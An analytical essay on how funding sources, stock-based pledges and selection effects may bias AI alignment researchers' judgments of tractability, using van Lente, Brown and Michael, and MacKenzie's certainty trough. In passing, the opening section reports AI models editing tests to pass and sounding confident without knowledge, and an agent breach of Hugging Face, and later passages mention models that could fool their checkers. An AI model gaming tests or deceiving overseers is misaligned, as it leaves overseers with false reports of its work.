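# How funding constraints shape researchers' beliefs about whether AI alignment is tractable

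## Alignment research, who pays for it, and what it means to call the problem tractable

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Alignment researchers also judge how hard the problem is, and governments, companies and the public rely on those judgments. Most of these researchers are paid by someone with a stake in the answer: a philanthropist looking for problems that money can solve, a company that wants to keep building, or a donor who gives out of fear. Nobody has directly measured whether the pay affects the judgments, but there are reasons to think it could bias them towards pessimism as well as optimism.

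Alignment is difficult partly because developers train large language models (the programs behind ChatGPT or Claude) rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They have a network of adjustable numbers learn to predict text, then train it further by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, such as a human rater's approval or a passed software test. These measures only approximate what the developers want. Raters tend to like confident answers, so training can make a model sound confident about things it doesn't know. A model can also pass a software test by editing the test.

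In a chatbot this is mostly a nuisance. Agents, which are models that carry out long chains of actions with little supervision, can do more damage. Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company called in two outside groups to investigate. A system more capable than its supervisors adds another difficulty, because people cannot grade work they cannot follow. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) urged immediate preparation for misaligned systems because many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, the wider field that includes alignment.

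In that call, Open Philanthropy gave two motivations for the work it wanted: developing safety techniques for agents near human level, and developing techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. A researcher can be hopeful about supervising near-human agents and still think nobody has any idea how to supervise a superintelligence. Both problems are called alignment, so whether "alignment is going well" is true may depend on which one the speaker means.

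### What funders mean by tractable

Tractability is how much progress extra money or effort would produce on a problem, which is different from how important the problem is. Preventing earthquakes, for example, would be enormously valuable, but spending a billion dollars on it would probably achieve nothing.

Many funders in this field choose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. The test comes out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and Open Philanthropy adopted it early on. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and later the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote it as a product:

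good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance here is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

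Suppose the world spends $200 million a year on a problem, and each 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million is a 0.5% increase, so it solves 0.05% of the problem. If annual spending grows to $2 billion, the same $1 million is a 0.05% increase and solves 0.005%. To make as good a case for that million as before, an applicant would have to argue that the problem is ten times as tractable.

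As alignment research receives more money, it becomes less neglected, so the case for further funding depends more on tractability. If a funder multiplies importance, tractability and neglectedness, a tractability of zero makes the product zero, however serious the danger. An applicant who writes that extra money would achieve nothing, or that AI companies will solve the problem anyway, has therefore argued against the grant by the funder's own method. It is safer for applicants to describe the problem as serious enough to need the money and solvable enough for the money to help.

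Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to found AI safety initiatives, states the test in a few lines of web copy: the world is not ready for transformative AI (importance), there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" (neglectedness), and "You could solve one" (tractability). This is recruiting material and shouldn't be read as a considered forecast. The test itself is reasonable, since a funder with a limited budget ought to prefer problems where its money makes a difference. Bias would enter only if people's answers about tractability changed because a grant depended on them.

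Calling alignment "tractable" can mean at least three things: that the problem is solvable at all, that it is solvable before companies build the systems that need the solution, or that more money would help. People often switch between these meanings, even though one can be true when another is false. Someone who believes that a sound method exists but would take thirty years to find, while dangerous systems will arrive in three, may still want to spend a great deal of money on delay. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field's debate takes place, comes close to this position. It describes catastrophe as near-certain if unaligned superintelligence arrives while alignment theory is anywhere near its current level. Its grantmaking strategy therefore concentrates on delaying or averting such a system, and on technical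 work ambitious enough that it might hold even for strongly superintelligent ones. An optimist might expect the companies' own teams to solve the problem in time, and conclude that outside donations add very little.

Whether more money would help also depends on staffing. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending for a year or two. But he added that when the team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find so few excellent grants ready to fund. This is a judgment about what more money could fund that year, and it is almost no evidence about whether alignment is solvable.

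A funder can award a grant without expecting the project to work. *Our grantmaking process*, one fund's account of its methods, commits the fund to asking what additional money would achieve and to "hits-based giving", which means backing projects with a high risk of failure if success would be valuable enough. An applicant to a fund like that can say openly that the odds are poor. This weakens the simplest version of the worry, that researchers must profess optimism to get funding, though they must still claim that the money has some chance of mattering.

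### Who has paid

For about its first fifteen years, the field depended on gifts from a few sympathisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 with backing from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Later money came from the investor Peter Thiel and from yearly appeals to readers of Yudkowsky's essays. These donors mostly gave because they were worried about the dangers of AI. The sums were small until January 2015, when Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants.

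Open Philanthropy changed the scale of alignment funding when it made risks from advanced AI a priority in 2016. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied most of its money. It funded university groups, independent nonprofits and, in 2017, OpenAI, which received $30 million over three years. For several years, one organisation's view of what was worth doing largely determined what independent researchers could afford to do.

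A second large funder appeared in February 2022. The FTX Future Fund, paid for by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed more than $130 million across its causes, including AI. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees would not receive the money they were still owed, and some faced the prospect that the bankruptcy estate would demand back what they had already received. Meta's shares, the source of much of Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two thirds of their value that same year, and Open Philanthropy raised its standard for new grants just as FTX's grantees came looking for help. Almost four years on, Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*,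 still described the movement as recovering.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, had meanwhile been hiring their own alignment researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams by the mid-2010s, and a group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new "superalignment" team, which it disbanded the following May. A researcher at a lab gets a salary, access to the strongest models, and computing power that few grants could cover. The labs do not publish what they spend on alignment research, so nobody can give a reliable total for the field.

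Governments were the last to start funding alignment research. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding, and the United States followed with a smaller one. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with £15 million, some of it from Amazon and Anthropic. The companies under study therefore partly fund even this government program.

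### The money at the end of 2026

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That figure covers global health, animal welfare and effective altruism as well as AI safety. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million safety grant from Coefficient, Stan reported.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects much more. In a September 2026 interview with Semafor, which Stan summarised, Berger projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That figure covers giving to every cause, of which AI safety would get an unknown share, and it comes from a model that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would list on the stock market. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached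 a similar figure, at least $37 billion a year, from what Pollard calls napkin math on the valuations of the leading American AI firms. Because both estimates start from AI valuations, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public at $83 a share, priced on 18 November 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a charitable Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for spending the money. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock to charity, and company matches would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. The seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their personal equity,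 worth $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the matches came to about $144 billion at the 23 November price. None of this money is set aside specifically for alignment, and the first $500,000 of a separate $50 million Anthropic commitment to Bay Area nonprofits went to recipients including a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. Still, 1% of the $144 billion would be forty times the Redwood grant.

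OpenAI has not listed, so half of Berger's condition remains unmet. In September it ruled out a 2026 flotation while its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised concerns about AI safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). He told Fortune that the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By 1 December the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that investors had shown less interest than OpenAI hoped, and that the company had cut its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

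### Why safety money follows AI share prices

The value of a pledge made in stock changes with the stock's price. In October, the Anthropic co-founders' pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the company's last private price, as Sataua calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). A month later, a higher stock price had raised the value of the same pledge to $112 billion. But between early trading on 19 November and the close on 23 November, the fund, pledges and matches lost about $12 billion in value by Canelakes's figures, more than Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes in twelve years.

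The older donors are exposed as well. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Pollard relays a spokesperson's statement that Moskovitz and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. That removes a private motive, but how much the nonprofit can spend still depends on the share price. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another long-standing safety donor, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that both men are "pretty leveraged into AI", in addition to the obvious exposure of lab employees and of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI. Chen wrote the questions for a strategy summit in October, and the first was how likely the frontier labs are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent passed on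 an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether such a crash might be fine, since safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

That reply has some merit. If share prices fall because the technology disappoints, the danger decreases along with the funding. But prices can also fall because of interest rates, a fraud or a lawsuit while the models remain as capable as ever, and the field would then lose income it still needed.

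Technology fortunes have long funded alignment research, so its dependence on volatile stock is not new, but the stock has changed. When the money came from Facebook shares, a finding that alignment was hopeless would not have affected their price. A researcher who now concludes that alignment cannot be solved in time, and that the labs should therefore stop, is arguing for something that would shrink the endowments behind many of the field's grants. This creates a motive to avoid that conclusion, though a fairly remote one for a graduate student on a stipend, and it is not evidence that the motive has influenced anyone. High valuations can also increase alarm. Investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect very powerful AI, and a donor who shares that expectation has more reason to be afraid and more money to act on that fear.

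### Three constraints and four routes

"Funding constraint" can mean scarcity, concentration or conditions, which need not occur together. Scarcity means too little money, as in the years of appeals to blog readers. Concentration means too few sources, so that one funder's opinion or bankruptcy affects everybody. Conditions are terms attached to the money, and they can be loose or tight. The guide to Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with stars on the favourites and daggers on those facing a high bar. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its Tinker service for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These credits would be of little use to someone who wanted to spend a year on theory.

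As of the end of 2026, the funding shortage looks likely to ease, at least for work the new donors like. It is harder to predict whether funding will stay concentrated. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half take part in its donation programme. That means many new donors, presumably with a range of opinions, but all holding the same stock.

Any of these constraints could affect what researchers say about tractability, and there are four routes by which it might happen.

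Strategic statement means telling a funder what it wants to hear without believing it. For example, an applicant calls a method promising in a proposal while privately thinking it is hopeless. The applicant's belief hasn't changed, so an anonymous survey should produce a different answer from the grant application.

Self-persuasion is coming to believe a position because one has to argue for it. For example, a grant applicant who calls a method promising for three years may come to believe that it is. The applicant would then express the same view in an anonymous survey as in the application, and might well still hold it after the grant ends. Psychologists would class this as a form of motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants.

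Selection changes a group's average belief through who joins, who stays and who gets funding, without any individual changing their mind. If people who think alignment is hopeless leave for other work, those who remain will be more hopeful on average, and all of them may be sincere. An institute funded by frightened donors can become less hopeful by attracting staff who share the fear. Detecting selection requires finding the people who left, and surveys of a field seldom include them.

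In problem choice, researchers move to questions that yield fundable results, and "the problem" comes to mean its easier parts. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that job and funding incentives work against ambition in AI safety research, and wished that the median researcher would take on harder problems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was unconvinced. He replied that the ambitious tone of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's workings from its internal numbers, had probably made that research a good deal worse, and that the field had overinvested in it. A move to smaller questions may therefore reflect either incentives or good judgment, and the two look alike from outside. Problem choice is also hard to detect because nobody has to say anything false. A researcher who reports steady progress on spotting deception in today's models may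 be right, and a listener may still conclude that the problem of aligning superintelligence is under control.

Researchers whose pay depends on alignment being tractable could still be right that it is. Showing that one of these routes operates would bear on how far to trust their testimony, but not on how hard the problem is. The routes also call for different evidence, so it matters which route each body of evidence in the following sections is about. An experiment in which volunteers are paid to argue a case can test self-persuasion, but it cannot show who leaves a field. A list of grants shows which topics got money, but not what researchers privately believe.

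## Theory: how fields that live on grants make and keep promises

Researchers who ask for money have to describe results that do not exist yet. The sociology of expectations studies how these descriptions affect the present by winning supporters, attracting money and creating obligations. They can have all these effects whether or not they turn out to be true. If a surgeon announces that pig organs will end transplant waiting lists within ten years, patients' groups may lobby for the research, investors may buy shares and a ministry may appoint a committee, all before anyone has transplanted a pig organ.

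The subject took shape in the 1990s and early 2000s and had its usual name by 2006, when Borup, Brown and colleagues published the editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. *About the network*, a self-description by the Expectations Network, which scholars formed in 2002, calls expectations "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies, though a group that studies expectations may be inclined to think so. Many of its examples come from fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology, where products may be years from use and backers have little to judge except researchers' promises. Work on aligning superintelligence has the same difficulty, since there is no superintelligent system yet on which to test a method.

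### How a promise becomes an obligation

In *Forceful Futures*, the Dutch innovation scholar Harro van Lente (2000) described how promises turn into requirements, a pattern called the promise-requirement cycle. He and Arie Rip had studied it in the rise of membrane technology. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some molecules through and holds others back. Engineers use membranes for jobs that have little else in common, such as taking salt out of seawater, cleaning the blood of kidney patients and separating gases.

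The cycle begins with a broad promise. Advocates grouped the separate jobs under one name, "membrane technology", and promised that it would matter to many industries. Hardly anyone practised it as a single field, so at first the name referred mainly to a hope. Then others, such as ministries and companies, put the promise on their own agendas. They don't have to believe fully in a new technology to set aside some money for it, because being left behind looks more expensive than a modest research programme.

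Once backers accept the promise, it becomes a requirement. People who have taken money for membrane technology have to produce some, so they turn the general hope into specific targets, such as a barrier that lets more water through or one that does not clog. In return they get a protected space, meaning a few years of money and staff during which nobody insists on a saleable product. They base new promises on what they achieve in that time. They can also use their failures, if they list them as problems for the next programme to solve.

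In this way, a phrase from speeches and reports gave rise to a community of people who worked on membranes and identified with the field. This could have happened without anyone lying, and the promise was fairly good, since membranes now do most of the world's desalination. Finding the cycle in a field is therefore no sign that its promises are empty, but it does suggest that researchers will choose problems that fit what they have promised and will find it awkward to announce that the original promise was a mistake.

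In *Hope Against Hype* (2003), the sociologist Nik Brown uses van Lente's work to explain why such fields often fail suddenly. Brown argues that early promises are almost bound to be exaggerated because modest ones attract too few allies. As problems pile up and doubts grow, advocates need the promise more, so they repeat it more firmly. Eventually they can't sustain the effort, and support collapses amid blame. A gradual retreat would presumably do less harm, but it is difficult because the backers' commitments depend on one another. An investor stays partly because regulators and patients' groups are on board, and a frank admission to one backer may soon reach the rest. If this account is right, a grant-dependent field's public confidence is least informative when the field is in the most trouble.

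### Pig organs and the memory of failed promises

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied what happens to expectations after a promise fails, using the case of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They drew on documents going back two decades or more, focus groups with members of the public, and long interviews with people from public and private research, policy and surgery.

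In the early 1990s, biologists learned to give pigs genes that made their tissue look more human to the immune system. This seemed likely to prevent hyperacute rejection, the rapid immune attack that destroys an animal organ soon after a transplant. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if, at fifty, "you will automatically go in and have your pig heart put in". The government's regulatory body included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist because, one regulator explained, everybody was thinking about whole organs and not about cells for treating the brain.

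Researchers made progress against hyperacute rejection but then found other immune barriers. Brown reports that results in animals were poor and that the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from Imutran, the leading British firm, almost overnight, just as leaked reports alleged that negative findings had been concealed. All of Brown and Michael's interviewees looked back on the early 1990s as a time of excessive hope. Some blamed commerce, because patients with pig organs would have needed drugs to suppress their immune systems, which was a huge market. A kidney surgeon blamed a prominent scientist with a "monocular view" for raising expectations too high, and admitted that he and many colleagues had not realised how long the work would take.

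The interviewees agreed about the past but drew opposite lessons for stem cells, which were then the new hope. The kidney surgeon expected stem cell research to progress quite quickly. He called putting a pig kidney into a human being "an unnatural thing to do" and saw no reason to expect the same biological obstacles with stem cells. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute expected stem cells to run into the same obstacles as pig organs. He thought people looking for money were under pressure to hype whatever they worked on, and he gave gene therapy as another example.

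Both men had an explanation for why pig organs had failed. The surgeon's was specific to pigs, but the researcher's was about fundraising, so it also applied to the next technology. Brown and Michael found that people close to laboratory research tended to generalise from the old failure, while those further away tended to distinguish failing innovations from promising new ones. They add that generalising from the failure discourages backers of stem cells, while making that distinction encourages them.

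This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Brown and Michael call their material a "small fieldwork snapshot", and they offered interviewees the story of early promise and later disappointment to see whether they would apply it to newer fields. Some interviewees may have accepted the story because it was offered to them. People also tend to revise their memory of what they expected to fit what happened. The older documents help here, but they record what people said in public at the time, not what they believed.

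When a promise fails, the harm can fall on people other than those who made it. Brown observes that when hopes for one technology fade, the group around it often moves to a new field with no record of disappointment. Members of a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease told Brown and Michael that they would hear of a breakthrough and then never hear of it again. One of them wanted scientists to withhold such news from the public until the treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. In Iceland, many people invested large sums in the genetics company deCODE after hearing of its prospects, and its shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

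Xenotransplantation did come back. In 2022, surgeons in Baltimore put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient, who survived for about two months. Surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient in 2024. The Roslin researcher had wondered whether there might one day be a "phase two", with new people and better techniques. The promise made in the 1990s was badly wrong about timing, and it is too early to judge how wrong it was in other respects.

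### Who is certain? The case of missile guidance

Brown and Michael explained the difference between their interviewees partly with an idea from Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh who studied how American engineers and officers came to regard nuclear missiles as accurate. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes how uncertainty changes with distance from the making of the knowledge. It starts fairly high among the makers, drops among people who use the knowledge without having made it, and is highest among people who are hostile to the whole enterprise or committed to a rival. He calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people closest to a technology trust it most and the ignorant fear it.

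Missile accuracy was hard to know because nobody could test it under the conditions that mattered. American crews fired test missiles over ocean ranges, never across the Arctic at Soviet silos. An article in The New York Review of Books described one resulting problem, known as "the bias factor". Missiles fired at the same point land in a scatter, and the bias is the distance from the centre of the scatter to the target. If half the warheads land within 200 metres of the centre, but the centre is 500 metres from the silo, the tight grouping is of little use. Engineers could measure and correct the bias on a test range, but they had to estimate it for a route that no missile had flown.

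MacKenzie's first group included the engineers and analysts who produced the accuracy figures. They were cautious because they knew how much judgment had gone into the figures, from the choice of tests to the assumptions in the simulations. The second group were officers, officials and planners who were loyal to the missile programme but had not done the measuring. They received a finished number, had plans that depended on it, and saw few of the reasons for doubt.

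People in the third group distrusted the programme or wanted something else. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, favoured bombers as the main American deterrent and made the missiles' unreliability a campaign issue. Opponents on the other side of politics used similar doubts to argue against the MX, a large new missile. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006), a commentary on MacKenzie's book *Inventing Accuracy*, quotes MacKenzie on how the same uncertainty was used to support manned bombers, a more dovish defence policy, radio guidance and bigger warheads. The test data were secret, but some of the critics' material came from insiders. The article on bias, for example, relied on interviews with scientists and former officials.

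The third group was the most doubtful, but not necessarily right. A post on an academic reading group's blog, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), uses MacKenzie's own history to argue that the missiles did become accurate enough for their purpose, and that many of the later critics were abusing science for political ends. The post also points out that the curve's horizontal axis is supposed to measure only distance from the work, but the far end consists of people with a political or professional reason to object. Goldwater's doubts came from his views on bombers and the Cold War, and learning more about guidance systems might not have reduced them. The curve therefore combines the effects of knowledge and interest without showing how much each contributes.

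The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen made a deeper criticism in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), based on interviews with climate modellers and time spent working among them. She found that some modellers were less able than some users to identify the shortcomings of their own models, whereas MacKenzie's curve assumes that the makers of knowledge are the best judges of its accuracy. She also found it hard to tell makers from users, because a climate model has many makers, each of whom relies on others for the parts they didn't build.

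Her material includes complaints from meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, quoted the passage. Isaac Held, a climate modeller, replied in the comments that some of his colleagues oversold their research while others were modest or even too critical of it, and that most spent the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. Both accounts could be true of different people at the same institution. If so, a person's distance from the work only weakly predicts their confidence in it.

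Brown and Michael amended the curve in two ways. First, it shows only one moment, whereas confidence in xenotransplantation shrank over the years until few people still felt certain. Second, one person can occupy two places on it. A scientist who is cautious in the laboratory, as a maker of knowledge, speaks with a user's certainty when raising money, often without feeling any contradiction.

### The two-sided funding case

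Applicants for alignment funding have a strong incentive to call the problem both serious and solvable, as a simple calculation shows. If *p* is the chance that alignment succeeds without a grant and *q* is the chance that it succeeds with one, the grant's expected benefit is *q* − *p* multiplied by the value of success.

Suppose three applicants agree about the stakes but not about how hard alignment is. The first thinks it is easy and that a grant would raise the chance of solving it from 95% to 96%. The second thinks it is nearly hopeless and that a grant would raise the chance from 1% to 1.2%. The third thinks it could go either way and that a grant would raise the chance from 40% to 45%. A funder who believed all three would value the third proposal at five times the first and twenty-five times the second. Applicants who see this have a reason to sound like the third, while people who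 sincerely hold the other two views have a reason not to apply.

However, the largest improvement can come from outside the middle of the range. A pessimist who believes that one neglected idea would raise the chance from 1% to 8% has a better case than any of the three. Researchers are penalized for saying that nothing would help, so a pessimist can avoid the penalty by having a plan, including a plan to delay dangerous systems instead of aligning them. Theory therefore gives reason to expect funded researchers to say that alignment is hard but their own approach might work, and no reason to expect them to be cheerful. A well-informed and disinterested person could also hold that opinion.

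Who funds researchers affects whether they find it harder to give up the claim that alignment is difficult or the claim that it is solvable. A donor who gives out of fear has little reason to support someone who says that alignment is easy. An AI company can easily accept that opinion, but an employee who calls the problem hopeless is implying that the company should stop building its product. Claims of danger can grow along with claims of progress. Brown noticed in biotechnology that grand promises fed public fears, because a technology powerful enough to transform medicine also sounds powerful enough to go badly wrong. Alignment researchers appeal to fear when they ask for money, so they have more reason than geneticists did to sustain it.

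OpenAI's short-lived superalignment team illustrates the promise-requirement cycle in this field and how it can break down. When OpenAI announced the team, it made a broad promise under a new name: to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. A four-year deadline turned the promise into a requirement, and the computing power set aside for the team served as a protected space. The team's leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team more than three years before the deadline. The protected space disappeared before anyone could find out whether the requirement was achievable, so the episode provides very little evidence about whether the promise was reasonable.

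### What the certainty trough predicts about alignment

MacKenzie's curve also yields predictions about alignment. They are extrapolations from missiles, and the missile case cannot confirm them.

Bench researchers, the people who design and run the experiments, should be fairly doubtful about their own methods. Someone who has built a detector for deceptive answers knows how many versions failed and which kinds of lie the test left out. This prediction is only about particular methods, and the same researcher might still be hopeful that the field will find a better one.

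On this theory, lab leaders and funders will tend to be more confident in those methods than the people who developed them. They mostly see a result as a summary or a score, after others have dealt with the failed runs, and they may already have planned a product launch or a grant programme around it. Some funders will be exceptions, such as a donor who gives because AI is terrifying but shares outsiders' suspicion that current methods are useless.

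Outside critics should be the most doubtful. They include campaigners for a halt to AI development, who are committed to a rival solution much as Goldwater was committed to bombers, and people who regard superintelligence as a distraction from the harm AI does now. Both groups would distrust a claim that alignment research is working, but their doubts would not show that the claim was false.

Lahsen's findings support a rival prediction. If the people who build a method grow attached to it, the most realistic judges may be slightly further from its development, such as the engineers who deploy it or the testers who are paid to break it. To compare the two predictions, researchers could ask a method's builders, its testers and the executives who rely on it to forecast the result of the same new test, then see whose forecasts are most accurate. Brown and Michael's amendment suggests also comparing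 what a researcher writes in a grant application with what the same researcher says in an anonymous survey. A large difference would suggest that the application was written strategically, while a small one could mean either that the researcher had been sincere all along or had come to believe the application.

A certainty trough in alignment would not by itself show that money had biased anyone. Executives might be more confident than their researchers because nobody tells them about the failed runs, which would happen even if everyone's salary were guaranteed. To show that funding had biased people, one would need to find that those equally close to the work differ in confidence depending on who pays them.

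### Can the theory tell good promises from bad ones?

Sociologists of expectations can describe how a promise attracts support, but their method can't show whether the promise is true. Researchers in membranes and in xenotransplantation both made large claims, recruited allies and won a protected space. The claims about membranes largely proved true, while those about pig organs went unfulfilled for a generation. An observer who had watched only the recruiting could hardly have told the two fields apart. *The business of expectations*, a study of the organisations that trade in promises about technology, calls the approach useful but arguably partial, because it does not explain why some promises are so much more influential than others.

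If social pressures shape everything engineers say about missiles, they presumably also shape what sociologists say about engineers. Loukissas worries that MacKenzie's claims might then be as baseless as those of the people he studied. Brown and Michael, who had a research council grant for their work, concede that their model is subject to the processes it describes.

Their defence is that they study how people use the future in the present and do not try to predict it. That describes their aims fairly, but it is not much help to someone deciding whether to trust an alignment researcher. A better reply is that people making such decisions have to rely partly on promises, and it helps them to know how readily others would have made the same promises if they were false. Bakker (2011), in *Competing expectations*, a thesis on the hydrogen car, points out that firms and governments cannot choose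 between emerging technologies on price and performance alone, because the technologies are not yet finished.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a listener thinks a problem is equally likely to be soluble or insoluble, and that funded researchers would promise progress 95% of the time if it were soluble and 90% of the time if it were not. Hearing the promise should raise the listener's estimate that the problem is soluble only from 50% to about 51%, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) is 0.51. If a researcher declines to promise anything, which happens 5% of the time for soluble problems and 10% of the time for insoluble ones, the estimate should fall to 33%. The promise is weak evidence because almost every researcher would make it either way. Declining is more informative because it puts the researcher's funding at risk. When donors give out of fear, expressing alarm carries little such risk,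 so a listener should learn more from hearing a researcher they fund say the problem is easier than it looked.

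## Theory: how selection alone can shift a field's average belief

Every researcher available to survey has chosen the field and found someone to pay for the work, so asking a hundred of them instead of one does not solve this selection problem. A survey of priests would find more belief in God than a survey of everyone who ever considered the priesthood, even if no priest had lied or changed their mind. The same may be true of alignment research if people who think alignment is hopeless rarely join the field or get funded.

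### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose many capable people each estimate how tractable alignment is, on a scale from 0 (hopeless) to 100 (certain to be solved). Their estimates form a bell curve centred on the truth, *T*, with a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how widely they disagree. As a group, then, they are right. But only those whose estimate is above some threshold *c* join the field or win funding. The average estimate among these entrants is

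*T* + *s*·λ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − *T*)/*s* and λ(*z*) = φ(*z*)/(1 − Φ(*z*))

Here *z* is the distance from the truth to the threshold, measured in standard deviations. φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(*z*) is the share of people beyond it. Since λ is always positive, requiring a minimum level of optimism always raises the average belief.

As an invented example, suppose the truth is 30, the standard deviation is 15 and the threshold is 40. Then *z* is 0.67, about a quarter of people are above the threshold, and λ is 0.319 divided by 0.252, or about 1.27. The entrants' average is 30 + 15 × 1.27, or about 49, which is 19 points too high even though every entrant is sincere.

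The most optimistic people may stay away too, because they expect the problem to be solved without them. Excluding everyone above 60 lowers the average only to about 47, since few people were that hopeful. The losses at the two extremes therefore don't cancel out.

Selection also makes the field look more united. Among everyone above 40, the standard deviation is about 7, half that of the whole population. An outsider who saw experts clustered around 49 might think the evidence had produced a consensus.

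The size of the error depends on how much people disagreed at the start. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 15, and the most hopeful quarter still entered, their average would be about 36. Selection should therefore distort the average most where evidence is thin and opinions vary widely, as they do about aligning superintelligence.

Donors moved by alarm shift the average in the opposite direction. If donors support only people whose estimate is below 20, a quarter of the population again qualifies, but their average estimate is about 11. If these donors and the hopeful ones funded equal numbers of researchers, the field's average would return to 30, the correct estimate, although nobody in the field would hold a view between 20 and 40.

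In the model, people's estimates differ only because of error. In reality, some people may be more hopeful because they have studied the problem longer, and the entrants could then be closer to the truth than the people who stayed out. The population's average estimate could also be wrong, and selection might happen to correct it.

### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) describes a selection process that acts on people's results instead of their opinions. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theoretical work, compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

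His main example is two imaginary newcomers with computer science degrees, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking. After a few months she understands why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He soon has some small but tangible results, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him.

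Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. But such progress is very hard to measure, unlike output, which is easy to measure. Nobody in the story behaves badly, and if Alice had stayed, her funders would have been right to notice that she had produced nothing.

This selection can change the field's average belief as well as its topics. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people like Alice put tractability at 20 and 50 people like Bob put it at 50, for an average of 35. If only 10 people like Alice and 40 like Bob remain two years later, the average is 44. Most of those who left were people like Alice, who had learned the most about the harder problem.

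Wentworth applies the same idea to the labs by imagining a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to build general AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views someone could stretch to permit racing. Sam adopts a version of Paul's position that is even friendlier to racing than Paul's own. The names clearly refer to real people, but Wentworth offers no evidence that any real executive chose this way.

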